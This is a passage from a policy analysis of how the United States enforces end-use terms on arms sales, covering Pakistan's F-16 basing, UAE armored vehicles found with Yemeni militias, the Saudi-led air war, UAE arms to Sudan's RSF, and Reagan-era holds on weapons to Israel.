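Thompson did not mention the February battle. An unnamed person who had seen the letter told *U.S. News* that it was a direct response to US concerns about F-16s over Kashmir, and the timing makes this plausible. But the text establishes only where Pakistan kept and operated the jets, not whether they fought on February 27, whether one fired the missile that India displayed, or whether using them to fight India would have broken the terms. Indian headlines about a rebuke for "misusing" F-16s therefore claimed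 more than Thompson did.

Limiting the complaint to location also spared Washington from taking sides between India and Pakistan. That may have been one of Thompson's reasons, but she never explained her choice.

She also raised a second problem, which got less attention. The US defense office in Pakistan had not been allowed to assess security weaknesses at the Pakistani bases for four years, Firstpost reported. American technicians were supposed to be watching the jets day and night during those years, but they could do that without studying how an intruder might get into the base. Pakistan had apparently been refusing these assessments since about 2015, well before the battle, yet the United States had kept supporting the jets throughout.

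### A probable match in GAO's audit

GAO's 2025 audit describes a case that looks very much like this one. The State Department confirmed that an unnamed partner had "relocated and operated" American fighter jets at bases the US government had not approved. It classified this as a security violation and wrote to the partner. In a separate passage, GAO describes one incident since 2019 in which a partner had not properly secured American items. The department judged it a *nonsubstantial* security violation and briefed Congress about it informally.

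Applying this to Pakistan requires two inferences. The first is that both passages describe the same incident. They probably do, because the department told Congress of only three violations in that period, and the other two were unauthorized transfers of vehicles. The second is that the partner was Pakistan. The audit's wording closely follows Thompson's letter, and the dates fit, but GAO does not name the country.

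If both are right, the "nonsubstantial" classification kept Pakistan eligible for American arms and meant the State Department did not have to report formally to Congress, so the informal briefing went beyond what the law required. The classification is defensible on the public facts, because Thompson warned that outsiders might get access to the technology and nobody has shown that any did. But officials could hardly be sure what had happened at bases where they had no monitors.

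### Support for the jets after the battle

On July 26, 2019, five months after the battle and shortly before Thompson wrote, the Pentagon notified Congress of a $125 million sale to Pakistan to support the technical security team. CLAWS says the sale covered 60 contractor representatives and interprets it as an attempt to tighten control over the F-16s after the battle.

The official text gives little support for that reading. According to the notice, reprinted in the Federal Register (2019), Pakistan had asked for a "continuation" of technical support. CLAWS itself says the teams had been in place since about 2012. Officials may have been keener to keep them there after February, but the arrangement was already a term of the sale.

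In September 2022 the Biden administration proposed a further $450 million of maintenance and support for the fleet, without new weapons or capabilities. In December 2025 the Trump administration went beyond maintenance with a $686 million package, described in a notice in the Congressional Record (2025). The package includes 92 sets of Link-16, an encrypted data link that resists jamming, along with new cryptographic and navigation equipment and refurbishment to keep the jets flying through 2040. Janes counted 72 F-16s in Pakistan's service and judged that Link-16 would make them more capable in combat by connecting them to command centers and ground units. Such a sale goes ahead unless Congress votes to stop it, and Dawn noted that Congress normally does not object.

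Together the three packages come to about $1.26 billion. The Pentagon justified the last one by the need for Pakistani and American forces to work together against terrorism. It also told Congress that Pakistan could give the technology "substantially the same degree of protection" as the United States does. Thompson had cast doubt on that in her letter, complaining of unapproved bases and blocked security assessments. The Pentagon may have had good grounds by 2025, such as new inspections, but it gave none in the notice.

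India and Pakistan had fought again in May 2025, seven months before the notice. The notice does not address whether Pakistan used F-16s in that fighting or kept them at approved bases. It states that the upgrade would require no additional American personnel in Pakistan, so the new equipment would not bring more monitors.

### Penalty, remedy or service

Closer monitoring was barely a penalty, because Pakistan had accepted the security team as a condition of buying the jets and in 2019 asked for the team to stay. The reprimand somewhat embarrassed Pakistan, but only because someone leaked it.

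The case for calling it a remedy is somewhat better. Technicians at Mushaf and Shahbaz can help keep Chinese visitors away from the jets, and they would presumably notice if a squadron left. But they can't guard a jet at a third base, which was the problem Thompson identified. To remedy that, Pakistan could commit to keeping the jets where they belonged, or the US could survey the forward bases and approve them for emergencies. Press accounts of the letter mention neither step, and they don't say whether Pakistan let the assessors back in.

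The 2019 sale is best described as a service, because it combined monitoring with the technical and logistics support that Pakistan's air force needs to keep flying. That need also gave Washington leverage. At the 2006 hearing, Hillen argued that Iran could no longer use the American aircraft it had bought under the Shah because it could not get spare parts. The United States could have withheld software, parts or upgrades until Pakistan reopened its bases to inspection, but it chose not to.

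Hillen's testimony also suggests why it didn't. He told the committee that during the 1990s, when the United States had no strategic relationship with Pakistan, the country had grown closer to China and Khan's network had spread. A new sale, he said, would restore American "access and influence". Pressler had drawn the opposite lesson in 1995, arguing that Pakistan had made its greatest nuclear progress while American aid was at its peak, and that the cutoff had led it to stop producing highly enriched uranium. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 with the sanctions still in force, so the cutoff had at best slowed the program.

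The officials who sold Pakistan the new jets clearly shared Hillen's view, and by 2019 Pakistan had an alternative supplier. CLAWS counted 98 JF-17s in Pakistan's air force that year, with another 50 of an improved model due by 2024, and predicted that tighter American control of the F-16s would make Pakistan rely more on the JF-17. If that prediction is right, each further restriction on the F-16s pushes Pakistan toward Chinese aircraft, which the United States does not monitor.

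## Holding deliveries during an investigation: US vehicles in Yemen

In 2019 the United States went beyond a private complaint and held back armored vehicles that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had ordered, because reporters had found vehicles from the same deal with militias in Yemen. After an inquiry that lasted more than a year, the State Department told some leaders in Congress it was satisfied that the UAE had made no transfers, and the Pentagon announced a sale of up to 4,569 vehicles. The State Department did not publish its findings.

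A coalition led by Saudi Arabia entered Yemen's civil war in 2015 to restore the internationally recognized government, after Iran-backed Houthi rebels took the capital. The UAE was Saudi Arabia's main partner, and the coalition included several Yemeni militias. From fiscal year 2015 through 2021, the Pentagon administered at least $54.6 billion of military support to the two Gulf states, according to GAO's *Yemen* (2022). The vast majority was arms and services they bought through the Foreign Military Sales program.

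### What CNN traced

Most of the evidence concerned mine-resistant ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs), heavy armored trucks that protect their crews against mines and roadside bombs. In 2014 the UAE agreed to a $2.5 billion deal for 4,569 surplus US Army MRAPs. The vehicles were Navistar MaxxPros, BAE Systems Caimans and Oshkosh M-ATVs.

CNN's *U.S. Weapons Falling into Wrong Hands, Devastation Left in Yemen* (2019), broadcast in February, followed American equipment to several armed groups. The network returned to the subject that October in CNN's *American weapons ended up in the wrong hands in Yemen*. Together the two investigations produced these main findings:

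| Item | Who had it | Evidence | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several MRAPs | Militias allied with the coalition | Navistar serial numbers; on one vehicle, an export sticker from Beaumont, Texas, to Abu Dhabi | February |
| MRAPs | A militia in the city of Taiz whose founder is on the US terrorism list | Images that CNN obtained | February |
| One MRAP | The Houthis | A serial number that matched the 2014 sale to the UAE | February |
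| TOW anti-tank missiles | Yemeni forces fighting the Houthis | Coalition sources and Saudi-backed media | February |
| A Caiman | Southern separatists | Film of the vehicle and a serial number on its air conditioner | October |
| A MaxxPro | The Giants Brigades, an ultraconservative militia that the UAE supported | The militia's own video | October |

The serial number on the Houthi vehicle and the Abu Dhabi sticker are the strongest evidence, because they connect particular vehicles to the UAE. The air conditioner is weaker evidence. Its American manufacturer told CNN that it had supplied the part to BAE in 2010 under a US government subcontract, which shows that the Caiman was American but not how it reached Yemen. CNN traced the vehicle to the 2014 deal, which is plausible because the Defense Security Cooperation Agency listed 1,150 Caimans in that deal. Video of a MaxxPro identifies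 only the model. Janes (2020) noted that Saudi-backed forces in Yemen also had American equipment, so a vehicle's make doesn't establish whether Saudi Arabia or the UAE supplied it.

The militia in Taiz was the Abu al-Abbas Brigade. The US Treasury had designated its leader a terrorist in October 2017 for alleged links to al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, according to Roque (2019). The finding about the brigade was the most alarming, but it rested on images, and the broadcast did not establish who had given the brigade its vehicles.

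CNN also interviewed a man who said he belonged to a secret Houthi unit and that some American technology had already gone to Iran. Houthi leaders denied that the unit existed. One anonymous source is weak evidence for such a serious claim, but the danger is real. The Pentagon warned in its 2020 notice to Congress that an adversary who learned the details of MRAPs could develop ways to defeat them.

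### Handover and capture

Losing a vehicle in battle is not a retransfer, although carelessness might make the loss a security violation.

The day after CNN published its findings, senators questioned General Joseph Votel, who commanded US forces in the Middle East. He emphasized battlefield losses, recalling that adversaries in Iraq had overrun American partners and taken their equipment, CNN reported. CNN correspondent Nima Elbagir answered on air that this was "not what happened here", because the UAE admitted giving the vehicles to groups under the coalition's authority.

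Each was right about some of the vehicles. The Houthis were the coalition's enemies, and the UAE later said that they had captured four vehicles. But the UAE defended the Giants Brigades' use of their vehicles and never described those as lost. CNN also did not report who had been driving the Houthis' MRAP when they captured it. A militia may have had it first, so the UAE may still have been responsible for an unauthorized handover.

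Saudi Arabia handed over the TOW missiles, if the reports were accurate. Coalition sources told CNN that the Saudis had airdropped them in 2015 to Yemeni forces on a front where one of the groups had links to al-Qaeda. An airdrop would have left the Saudis unsure who would pick up the missiles.

### The inquiry and the hold

The Pentagon told CNN in February 2019 that it had not authorized Saudi Arabia or the UAE to transfer MRAPs or any other military hardware to third parties. Votel repeated this to the Senate. The State Department and the Pentagon were investigating, but Votel also argued against ending support for the coalition, saying that doing so would remove the "leverage we have to continue to influence them".

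The United States made little use of that leverage at first. On May 24, while the inquiry was open, the State Department approved a $102 million sale of Javelin anti-tank missiles to the UAE (Defense Security Cooperation Agency, *United Arab Emirates (UAE)*, 2019). The same month, the Trump administration declared an emergency to bypass Congress on $8.1 billion of arms for Saudi Arabia, the UAE and other countries. Congress passed three resolutions to block those sales, but President Trump vetoed them in July.

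Officials from both departments visited the UAE in September to find out what had happened to its MRAPs. In October, after CNN reported that separatists were using some of the vehicles against the Yemeni government, House members demanded an urgent briefing. In their letter, which Vote Smart reproduces, they asked how the administration would improve end-use monitoring.

The State Department gave its first substantial account of the inquiry in a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, which CNN obtained in November. The department blamed the delay on the "continued insufficient responses" of both governments. It said a visit to Saudi Arabia would follow that month, and that it then expected to have a full account of where the equipment was and whether anyone had violated the agreements. A coalition spokesman replied that all the required information was available.

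Congressional sources revealed the hold the same month, saying it applied to the latest outstanding delivery of MRAPs to the UAE (CNN, *Under shroud of secrecy US weapons arrive in Yemen despite Congressional outrage*). CNN later described it more broadly as a hold on further deliveries of US hardware, but MRAPs were the only withheld equipment it named.

The hold gave the UAE a reason to cooperate, since the vehicles would not arrive until the inquiry ended. But two US officials told CNN that the inquiry took more than a year, and one source blamed Emirati delaying tactics. The UAE may not have needed the vehicles urgently. It had announced in July 2019 that it was withdrawing its troops from Yemen, and by then it had received at least 815 surplus MaxxPros, according to Janes.

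### The clearance of May 2020

The inquiry ended in early 2020. The State Department told some congressional leaders that it was "satisfied no actual transfers were made" and had made sure the UAE understood its agreements, according to a source with knowledge of the inquiry cited in CNN's *The US cleared the way for a new arms sale*. Publicly, the department said only that the UAE now had "a better understanding" of its monitoring obligations. It later told GAO that it had resolved the issue and considered the matter closed.

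These statements are hard to reconcile, because if the UAE had transferred nothing, it is unclear what it had misunderstood. An aide to Michael McCaul, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the department had briefed the committee on its inquiry "into the unauthorized re-transfer of MRAPs", as though the retransfer were a fact. When CNN asked whether the inquiry had cleared the UAE, she referred the network back to the department.

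On May 7 the Pentagon formally notified Congress of the sale of up to 4,569 MRAPs for an estimated $556 million (Department of Defense, *Arms Sales Notification*, 2020). It gave the same assurance about protecting the technology that it would give for Pakistan's F-16 upgrade in 2025. The sale would require no additional American personnel in the UAE, according to the notice, which does not mention Yemen or the inquiry.

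The clearance probably let a delayed purchase continue rather than offering the UAE a second fleet. The 2014 notice had covered the refurbishment of exactly 4,569 vehicles that the Army was selling separately, and CNN described the 2020 sale as the next phase of the same deal.

Politics affected the timing. One senior official told CNN that the Emiratis "didn't feel they'd done anything wrong", a bad sign for future compliance, and that the message from the top was that Trump wanted the sale done. Another said it "felt like a good time to push this through", while the pandemic occupied Congress. Both spoke anonymously, and neither said anyone had ordered investigators to reach a particular conclusion. The leaders of the foreign affairs committees in both chambers had reviewed and approved the sale, according to McCaul's aide. Senators Warren and Chris Murphy objected and asked the administration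 to publish its findings.

A formal finding that the UAE had made an unauthorized transfer would have had limited legal effect, because the penalty does not stop cash sales. But the department would have had to report even a minor transfer to Congress, where majorities had voted to block Gulf arms sales the year before. It did not have to make that report because it concluded that there had been no transfer.

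### Whether supervised militias count as a transfer

The Emirati defense may explain how the department reached its conclusion. In February 2019 a senior UAE official told CNN that the Giants Brigades were "part of Yemeni forces" and under direct Emirati supervision, so the vehicles had stayed in the "collective possession" of the coalition. In October another official said that, apart from the four captured vehicles, nobody had used American equipment without direct UAE oversight.

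The AECA lets a buyer hand items to its own agents, so the UAE's best argument would have been that the militiamen were acting as its agents. Close supervision would support that argument, especially if Emirati officers issued the vehicles, directed the missions and could take the vehicles back. But the UAE weakened its case by calling the brigades part of Yemeni forces, which placed them in another country's military. The buyer was also the UAE rather than the coalition, and CNN reported that the 2014 contract named the UAE as the vehicles' final user.

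The events of August 2019 made the argument harder to sustain. UAE-backed southern separatists used an American Caiman to fight the Yemeni government in Shabwah province, and the Giants Brigades joined them. Either the UAE was supervising those vehicles while they were used against the government that the coalition had gone to war to restore, which raises the question of a purpose violation, or the vehicles had left its control. In February, CNN had also filmed MRAPs with stickers marking them as a militia's property.

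Supervision can also end while a militia still has the equipment. After the UAE announced in December 2025 that it was withdrawing from Yemen, the Giants Brigades turned to Saudi Arabia for support, Janes reported. If the Brigades still had their MRAPs, the UAE could no longer plausibly claim to possess the vehicles.

The US government never publicly accepted the Emirati argument. In November 2019 a State Department official told CNN that the United States did not prohibit "Gulf coalition forces" from using American MRAPs in Yemen. That would allow Emirati soldiers to drive their own vehicles there, but would allow a militia to drive them only if "coalition forces" includes militias. The Pentagon had said it had authorized no transfer to third parties.

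Investigators may have adopted the broad reading, which would let any buyer equip a proxy force and call it supervision. They may instead have found that the UAE had recovered the vehicles, which would mean that the inquiry had achieved something. Or they may have lacked proof from a government that was slow to answer their questions.

According to GAO's 2025 audit, the State Department told Congress about two unauthorized vehicle transfers. One may have been the UAE's, which would contradict the clearance.

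### What happened in Saudi Arabia's case

Much less is known about the Saudi inquiry. American officials carried out a special inspection in 2019 and 2020 to investigate an allegation that Saudi Arabia had air-dropped two TOW missiles in Yemen in 2015 and lost control of them. GAO does not report what the officials concluded. Saudi officials did not answer when CNN asked in May 2020 whether the United States had cleared Saudi Arabia too.

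It is also unclear whether the inspectors examined Saudi Arabia's armored vehicles as closely as the UAE's. CNN reported no hold on Saudi deliveries. In late October 2019, while the inquiry was open, a Saudi-registered ship sailed with its tracking system off and unloaded Oshkosh armored vehicles at night in the Yemeni port of Aden. The coalition's spokesman called claims that a third party would receive the equipment "unfounded". The United States allowed coalition forces to use American vehicles in Yemen, so shipping them there was not in itself a violation.

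### The air war

The coalition's air strikes raised the separate question of whether Saudi Arabia and the UAE were using American weapons for purposes the United States had not authorized. A strike in August 2018 hit a school bus and killed forty children (Vittori, 2019, *American Weapons in the Wrong Hands*). United Nations investigators described dozens of coalition strikes that killed or injured civilians, including hospital patients and guests at weddings and funerals. They found reasonable grounds to believe that coalition members had violated the laws of war.

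GAO looked for US investigations of possible misuse by the two countries from fiscal year 2015 through 2021. The Pentagon had reported no such incidents to the State Department, and the State Department could not provide evidence that it had investigated any.

The State Department objected that GAO's draft contained "significant factual and analytical errors" and said that it and its partner agencies had routinely investigated reports of civilian harm, unauthorized use and unauthorized transfers. GAO reviewed the extra documents the department sent and said they did not fundamentally change its findings. The investigations GAO could confirm, including those of the MRAPs and the TOW missiles, all concerned transfers. GAO did not conclude that either country had misused American weapons, but if the department routinely investigated reports of civilian harm and unauthorized use, it should have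 been able to produce a record of at least one such investigation.

Part of the problem was that neither department's policy defined "misuse", and officials at both told GAO that harming civilians would not necessarily qualify. Pentagon policy required embassy officers to report any sign that a partner was using American arms against "anything other than legitimate military targets", but DSCA expected a report only if an officer had credible information that the partner had broken the laws of war. The American office that managed most sales to Saudi Arabia did not track how the Saudis used the equipment, and generally did not consider past use when it developed new sales.

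The coalition had its own investigative team, which an American adviser had helped set up. By March 2021 the team had completed 219 investigations and presented 48 of them to the press. It accepted responsibility for civilian casualties in eight of those cases and for damage to civilian objects in four. The UN investigators were troubled that the team often blamed a "technical error" but the coalition did not appear to change its procedures.

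In September 2018 the State Department came close to admitting that the two countries had broken their terms. A new law required it to certify whether they were reducing the risk to civilians, including by complying with their arms agreements. It certified that they were, but wrote in the supporting memo that they were following the agreements "with rare exception", without explaining the exceptions. When members of Congress asked how it could certify compliance while acknowledging violations, the department gave examples of what the coalition was doing to protect civilians.

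The law called for two further certifications in 2019, and the department submitted neither. Its lawyers reasoned that the only penalty for failing to certify was a cutoff of funds for refueling coalition aircraft in flight, and the United States had already stopped that refueling in November 2018 by agreement with the Saudis. GAO said the duty to certify still applied. In April 2026 the department still maintained that it did not.

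The State Department carried out one of GAO's recommendations by adopting its 2023 process for reviewing reports of civilian harm. The other three were still open in 2026, including one that the Pentagon tell its officers how to report suspected misuse in Yemen.

### Limits on offensive arms to Saudi Arabia

While the agencies did not investigate misuse, successive presidents restricted and restored arms sales as a matter of policy. According to Vittori, President Obama limited arms sales to the coalition and intelligence cooperation with it in 2016, and President Trump lifted those limits in March 2017. In February 2021 President Biden announced he would end American support for "offensive operations" in Yemen. The State Department paused two munitions sales to Saudi Arabia, citing concern about civilian casualties.

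None of this required a finding that Saudi Arabia had violated its terms. The department also had to decide which weapons were offensive, and officials told GAO that they had no specific definition. Instead, they considered the threats to Saudi Arabia's borders and infrastructure. In November 2021 they approved a sale of air-to-air missiles on the grounds that the Saudis used them against airborne attacks, not targets on the ground. The distinction between offensive and defensive weapons is reasonable for an air-to-air missile but much less clear for a bomb or a fighter jet, which can serve either purpose.

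The Biden administration lifted the suspension on air-to-ground munitions in August 2024, more than two years after a truce had largely stopped the Saudi air strikes. The pause lasted much longer than the hold on the UAE's vehicles, and the Saudis changed their conduct in Yemen before it ended. But the truce also had other causes, so the pause does not fully explain the change.

### Later questions about the UAE in Libya and Sudan

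In June 2019, while the MRAP inquiry was still open, fighters loyal to Libya's recognized government found four American Javelin missiles at a base captured from the forces of Khalifa Haftar, whom the UAE supported. Markings suggested that the United States had originally sold the missiles to the UAE, and the State Department said it was seeking more information, according to AFP's *US says investigating missile find at Libya rebel base* (2019). Janes reported that the UAE denied owning the weapons.

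In July France's defense ministry said the missiles were French. France had bought them from the United States, and they were damaged and awaiting destruction. So American weapons had ended up at a rebel base, but the UAE was apparently not responsible. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2019) did find that the UAE, Jordan and Turkey "routinely and sometimes blatantly supplied weapons" to the two sides despite a UN embargo. In its summary, the panel does not say that any of those weapons were American.

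In November 2024 Senator Chris Van Hollen and Representative Sara Jacobs introduced resolutions to block arms sales to the UAE unless the administration could verify that the UAE was not arming the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that has been at war with Sudan's army. Investigators have accused the RSF of mass atrocities. The assurance in dispute covered arms from any source, not only American equipment.

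Brett McGurk, the White House coordinator for the Middle East, wrote back on December 18 that the UAE had told the administration it was not transferring any weapons to the RSF "and will not do so going forward". He acknowledged receiving reports that suggested otherwise, according to Al-Monitor (2024). The Sudan Tribune (2025) reported that McGurk promised to monitor the UAE's conduct and assess by January 17, three days before President Biden left office, whether its assurances were credible.

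On January 24, the two lawmakers announced that an administration briefing and recent reporting had confirmed that the UAE was still arming the RSF (Office of Representative Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Van Hollen Confirm UAE Providing Weapons to RSF in Sudan*, 2025). The New Arab's *US lawmakers find UAE provides weapons to Sudan RSF; UAE denies this* reports the UAE's denial. The briefing is not public, so the finding rests on the lawmakers' account of it.

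Neither the lawmakers nor McGurk said that the weapons were American. If they were not, the UAE had broken a promise to Washington without violating the terms of any US arms sale, and the AECA's penalties did not apply. Congress could still block new sales, but probably only by overriding a veto. In March 2025, Van Hollen and Jacobs reintroduced a bill to ban arms sales to the UAE until it stopped supporting the RSF, according to Van Hollen's office.

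The evidence of Emirati involvement grew after that. The Human Rights Watch investigation *From Bogotá to El Fasher* (Shea, 2026) found that an Abu Dhabi security company had hired hundreds of Colombian contractors who deployed to fight alongside the RSF. Contractors were in El Fasher in October 2025, when the RSF captured the city and committed widespread killings and rape. In August 2026 Van Hollen and 20 other Democratic senators were still urging the Trump administration to stop selling arms to the UAE, according to Common Dreams' *'Words Are Not Enough'* (2026). The administration had meanwhile agreed to expand the UAE's access to advanced AI chips.

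## Suspending deliveries without ruling on the violation: Israel, Argentina and Indonesia

In July 1982 the Reagan administration told Congress that Israel "may" have violated its arms agreement with the United States by using American weapons in Lebanon. Days later the administration stopped supplying Israel with cluster munitions, and it kept the ban for more than six years. Neither the President nor Congress decided whether Israel had violated the agreement. The inquiry into the UAE's armored vehicles did reach a verdict, although the State Department did not publish it.

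Six of the nine cases in the Congressional Research Service's 2012 review concern Israel. In four of them, an administration reported a possible violation but never ruled on it. In the other two, the administration cleared Israel.

### What Israel had promised

Israel made its basic commitment in the Mutual Defense Assistance Agreement it signed with the United States in July 1952. It promised to use American equipment only for internal security, "its legitimate self-defense", the defense of "the area of which it is a part", or United Nations security measures. It also promised not to commit "any act of aggression against any other state". Neither the agreement nor the AECA defines these terms.

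Israel accepted narrower terms for cluster munitions, bombs or shells that scatter small bomblets over a wide area. Both governments kept these terms secret, but the press learned the outline. In 1976 Israel agreed to use the weapons only against military targets and organized Arab armies, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US scholar documents widespread Beirut cluster bombing*. *Behind the cluster bomb controversy*, an earlier Monitor article, adds that Israel could use them only in a full-scale war in defense of its territory.

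An investigator can check these terms more easily than a promise of self-defense, because unexploded bomblets show where the weapons landed.

### The violation that Washington confirmed in 1978

Israel invaded southern Lebanon in March 1978 to attack Palestinian bases. On April 5 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance wrote to the Speaker of the House that a violation of the 1952 agreement "may have occurred". He recommended no further action, citing the Middle East peace negotiations and Israel's assurance that it intended to withdraw. State Department spokesman Tom Reston said the words "may have" came from the statute, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *State Dept. Insists That Israel May Have Violated Arms Accord with U.S.* He said the scale and duration of the invasion raised serious questions, but so did the issue of when a state may use force against hostile groups that its neighbor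 fails to control.

The department was much blunter about cluster bombs. The Press' *Israelis used outlawed bombs* (1978) reported that, a few days after Vance's letter, another spokesman said Israel had used them in Lebanon and violated the restrictions on them. He added that the United States would keep supplying arms. An official estimated that Israel had at least $4 billion worth of arms on order.

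Israel told Washington that it had aimed only at military targets, and State Department sources said the limited independent information did not contradict this. Israel also apologized, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel Apologizes to U.S. for Using Cluster Bombs in Lebanon*. The department said it was holding talks to ensure Israel observed the restrictions in future.

The common statement that Washington has never found Israel in violation needs a qualification, because a State Department spokesman told reporters in 1978 that Israel had broken its terms. That answer was not a formal finding, so it triggered none of the AECA's penalties.

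### The ban of July 1982

Israel invaded Lebanon again in June 1982, this time advancing to Beirut and besieging the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) there. Reports soon followed that Israel was using American cluster weapons in populated areas. At a press conference on June 30, Reagan said his administration was reviewing whether Israel had used American weapons offensively, "as we must by law", and called the situation "very ambiguous" (Jewish Virtual Library's *Press Conference on Israeli Invasion of Lebanon*).

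The administration then sent its letter to Congress on July 15, according to the Congressional Research Service. The State Department classified it, and a spokesman later cited the "delicate state" of negotiations over Lebanon. Senate sources made the text public only on April 1, 1983, according to the Institute for Palestine Studies (1983).

Israel's formal reply to American questions arrived at about the same time. Israel Radio reported that Israel denied any violation, arguing that Syria's entry had turned the fighting into a full-scale war and that Israel had used the bombs only for defense and against military targets. A White House official called the reply "inconclusive" and said Reagan could accept Israel's assurances, stop supplying cluster weapons for good, or suspend shipments indefinitely while he considered the matter further.

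On July 19 the Reagan White House halted shipments of "artillery projectiles or other cluster bomb unit-related materials" until it had finished studying the reply. The order did not affect other military shipments to Israel, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Reagan Halts Shipment of Cluster Bombs to Israel Pending Review*. About a week later Reagan extended the halt indefinitely. State Department spokesman Dean Fischer stressed that this was a policy decision, not a legal determination, and said "no further action is contemplated at this time".

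Officials were vague about what they were withholding. They first spoke of 1,400 rounds of cluster ammunition. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Reagan in Policy Decision Suspends Indefinitely Delivery of Cluster Bombs to Israel* reported that Fischer then referred to 155-millimeter artillery shells and would not say whether these were the same rounds. The Christian Science Monitor's *US extends cluster-bomb ban* put the number of shells at 4,000.

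The ban had little effect on Israel. It still had large stocks of cluster weapons and manufactured its own, over which the United States had no control. It probably did not need the shells to continue the siege. When Reagan extended the ban, Israeli aircraft, artillery and gunboats had been bombarding west Beirut for six days.

### An investigation that lapsed

Some of the best evidence of how Israel had used the weapons came from outside the government. Franklin Lamb, a lawyer who had worked for the House Judiciary Committee, documented damage and casualties from cluster weapons in 18 areas of Lebanon, including 14 places in west Beirut. He collected 75 affidavits from medical staff at 19 hospitals and clinics, and brought parts of four types of American-made munitions back to the United States. Lamb concluded that children, the elderly and known civilians made up at least three quarters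 of the injured.

That proportion does not show whom Israel was aiming at. Lamb heard of many children who had been drawn to unexploded bomblets on the ground, which can injure people long after an attack on a military target. But the locations were hard to reconcile with a promise to use the weapons only against organized armies.

Israel did not dispute that some had landed in civilian areas. An embassy spokesman, Nachman Shai, said the PLO had placed its heavy weapons there and was now so large and well armed that it was "very much a regular army". Calling the PLO a regular army was a second way of satisfying the 1976 terms. Syria plainly had an organized Arab army, but the PLO counted as one only if Washington accepted Israel's description.

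Washington neither accepted nor rejected it. In October 1982 a State Department official conceded that the United States was only "watching" the situation and was unlikely to make findings soon, if at all. Clement Zablocki, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had said that Israel broke the law by using American weapons in the invasion. His committee held hearings in July and August, some closed, but Congress did not use its own power to declare Israel ineligible.

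Reagan lifted the ban in November 1988, after Israel promised not to use the weapons against civilians. An American embassy spokesman said there was no reason to keep the embargo if selling the bombs would increase Israel's security (Los Angeles Times' *Bomb Sales to Israel OKd*). By January 1990 the United States had still not delivered any, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. Has No Evidence That Israel Sold Cluster Bombs to Ethiopia*, which suggests Israel had not been waiting for them. The same article reports that the United States suspected Israel of exporting cluster bombs itself, though the State Department had no clear physical evidence.

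### Seventy-five fighters

Reagan also held up a $2.7 billion sale of 75 F-16 fighters, which Israel wanted much more. On June 13, 1982, a week after the invasion began, he delayed the formal notice to Congress, and for nine months his administration gave no reason.

On March 31, 1983, someone at a speech in Los Angeles asked Reagan whether he would release the planes. He answered that American weapons had to be for defensive purposes. While Israeli forces were occupying a country that had asked them to leave, he said, "we are forbidden by law to release those planes", according to the Reagan Library transcript (1983).

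Taken literally, this was close to saying that Israel was violating its terms. Reagan's officials corrected him the next day. They said no law prohibited the sale, but approving it while Israeli forces were in Lebanon would violate the law's spirit. Deputy spokesman Alan Romberg insisted that Reagan was not making a determination. Asked why the Pentagon was meanwhile selling Israel 200 Sidewinder air-to-air missiles, Romberg called it a "question of judgement" (Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *State Department Explains Reason for Holding Up Jets Sale to Israel*).

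The officials said they would withhold approval until Israeli forces left Lebanon. The administration instead notified Congress of the F-16 sale in May 1983, after Israel signed an agreement with Lebanon to withdraw. Syria had rejected the agreement, and some Israeli troops stayed in southern Lebanon until 2000. A department spokesman acknowledged that the timing was related to the agreement, but also cited new Soviet air defenses in Syria. Deliveries would begin 11 months later than planned, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. to Sell F-16 Planes to Israel*.

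This hold was better suited to pressuring Israel than the ban on shells, because Israel could not make its own F-16s and knew after March what Washington wanted in return. But it is hard to say how much the hold contributed to the withdrawal agreement, because Secretary of State George Shultz had negotiated it in person and Israel had its own reasons to sign.

### The reactor raid and other Israeli cases

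The table compares the six cases in the Congressional Research Service's review.

| Year | Israeli operation | Official US position | What Washington withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Hostage rescue at Entebbe, Uganda | No violation | Nothing |
| 1978 | Invasion of southern Lebanon | "May have" violated the 1952 agreement; did violate cluster bomb limits | Nothing |
| 1979 | Operations in Lebanon | "May have" violated | Nothing |
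| 1981 | Air raid on Iraq's nuclear reactor | "May have" violated | 16 aircraft, for up to ten weeks |
| 1982 | Invasion of Lebanon | "May have" violated | Cluster munitions for six years; the F-16 sale for 11 months |
| 1985 | Bombing of PLO headquarters in Tunis | No violation | Nothing |

In August 1979 Vance reported another possible violation, after Israeli air operations over Lebanon that included the first combat use of American F-15s. Israeli military sources replied that their purchase agreements limited specific items such as cluster bombs but did not restrict the use of the planes in such operations (Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Israel Denies Violation*). But the 1952 agreement covers all equipment that Israel acquires from the United States. Israel also argued that the raids were self-defense, which was a better argument.

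On June 7, 1981, Israeli pilots flew American F-16s to Iraq and destroyed a nuclear reactor. Three days later Secretary of State Alexander Haig reported a possible violation to Congress, and President Reagan suspended the delivery of four more F-16s. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had urged a halt to arms deliveries, and Haig had opposed it, according to The New York Times' *Biden Is Not the First U.S. President to Cut Off Weapons* (2024).

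In July an Israeli air strike on Beirut killed an estimated 300 civilians, and Reagan held back another ten F-16s and two F-15s. By then, Haig said, the legal review of the reactor raid was largely complete, but the administration kept holding the planes while it waited to see whether a new ceasefire on the Lebanese border would last (Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *U.S. to See if Cease-fire Holds Before Resuming Delivery of F-16s*). The administration could shift the reason for the suspension from the raid in Iraq to the fighting in Lebanon, without explaining whether Israel had resolved the original concern, because it had never imposed a legal penalty.

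Reagan released all 16 aircraft on August 17. Haig told reporters that the administration had not concluded whether the raids were offensive or defensive. "It wasn't necessary to make a legal judgment," he said, because the suspension had already expressed American discomfort (NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan allows delivery of fighters to Israel*). A PLO spokesman said nobody had taken the embargo seriously. The PLO was not an impartial source, but Moshe Arens, who chaired the Israeli parliament's foreign affairs and security committee, also said he had expected the embargo to end.

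Administrations could rule on self-defense when they wanted to. In July 1976 the State Department took less than two weeks to declare that the Entebbe rescue complied with the 1952 agreement. The Reagan administration made no legal judgment on the reactor raid, but it was willing to make one that cleared Israel after the Tunis raid in October 1985. It said the bombing "cannot be condoned" but was "understandable as an expression of self-defense". Tunis was the harder case, since Israel had bombed a country with which it was not at war.

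### Cluster munitions in 2006

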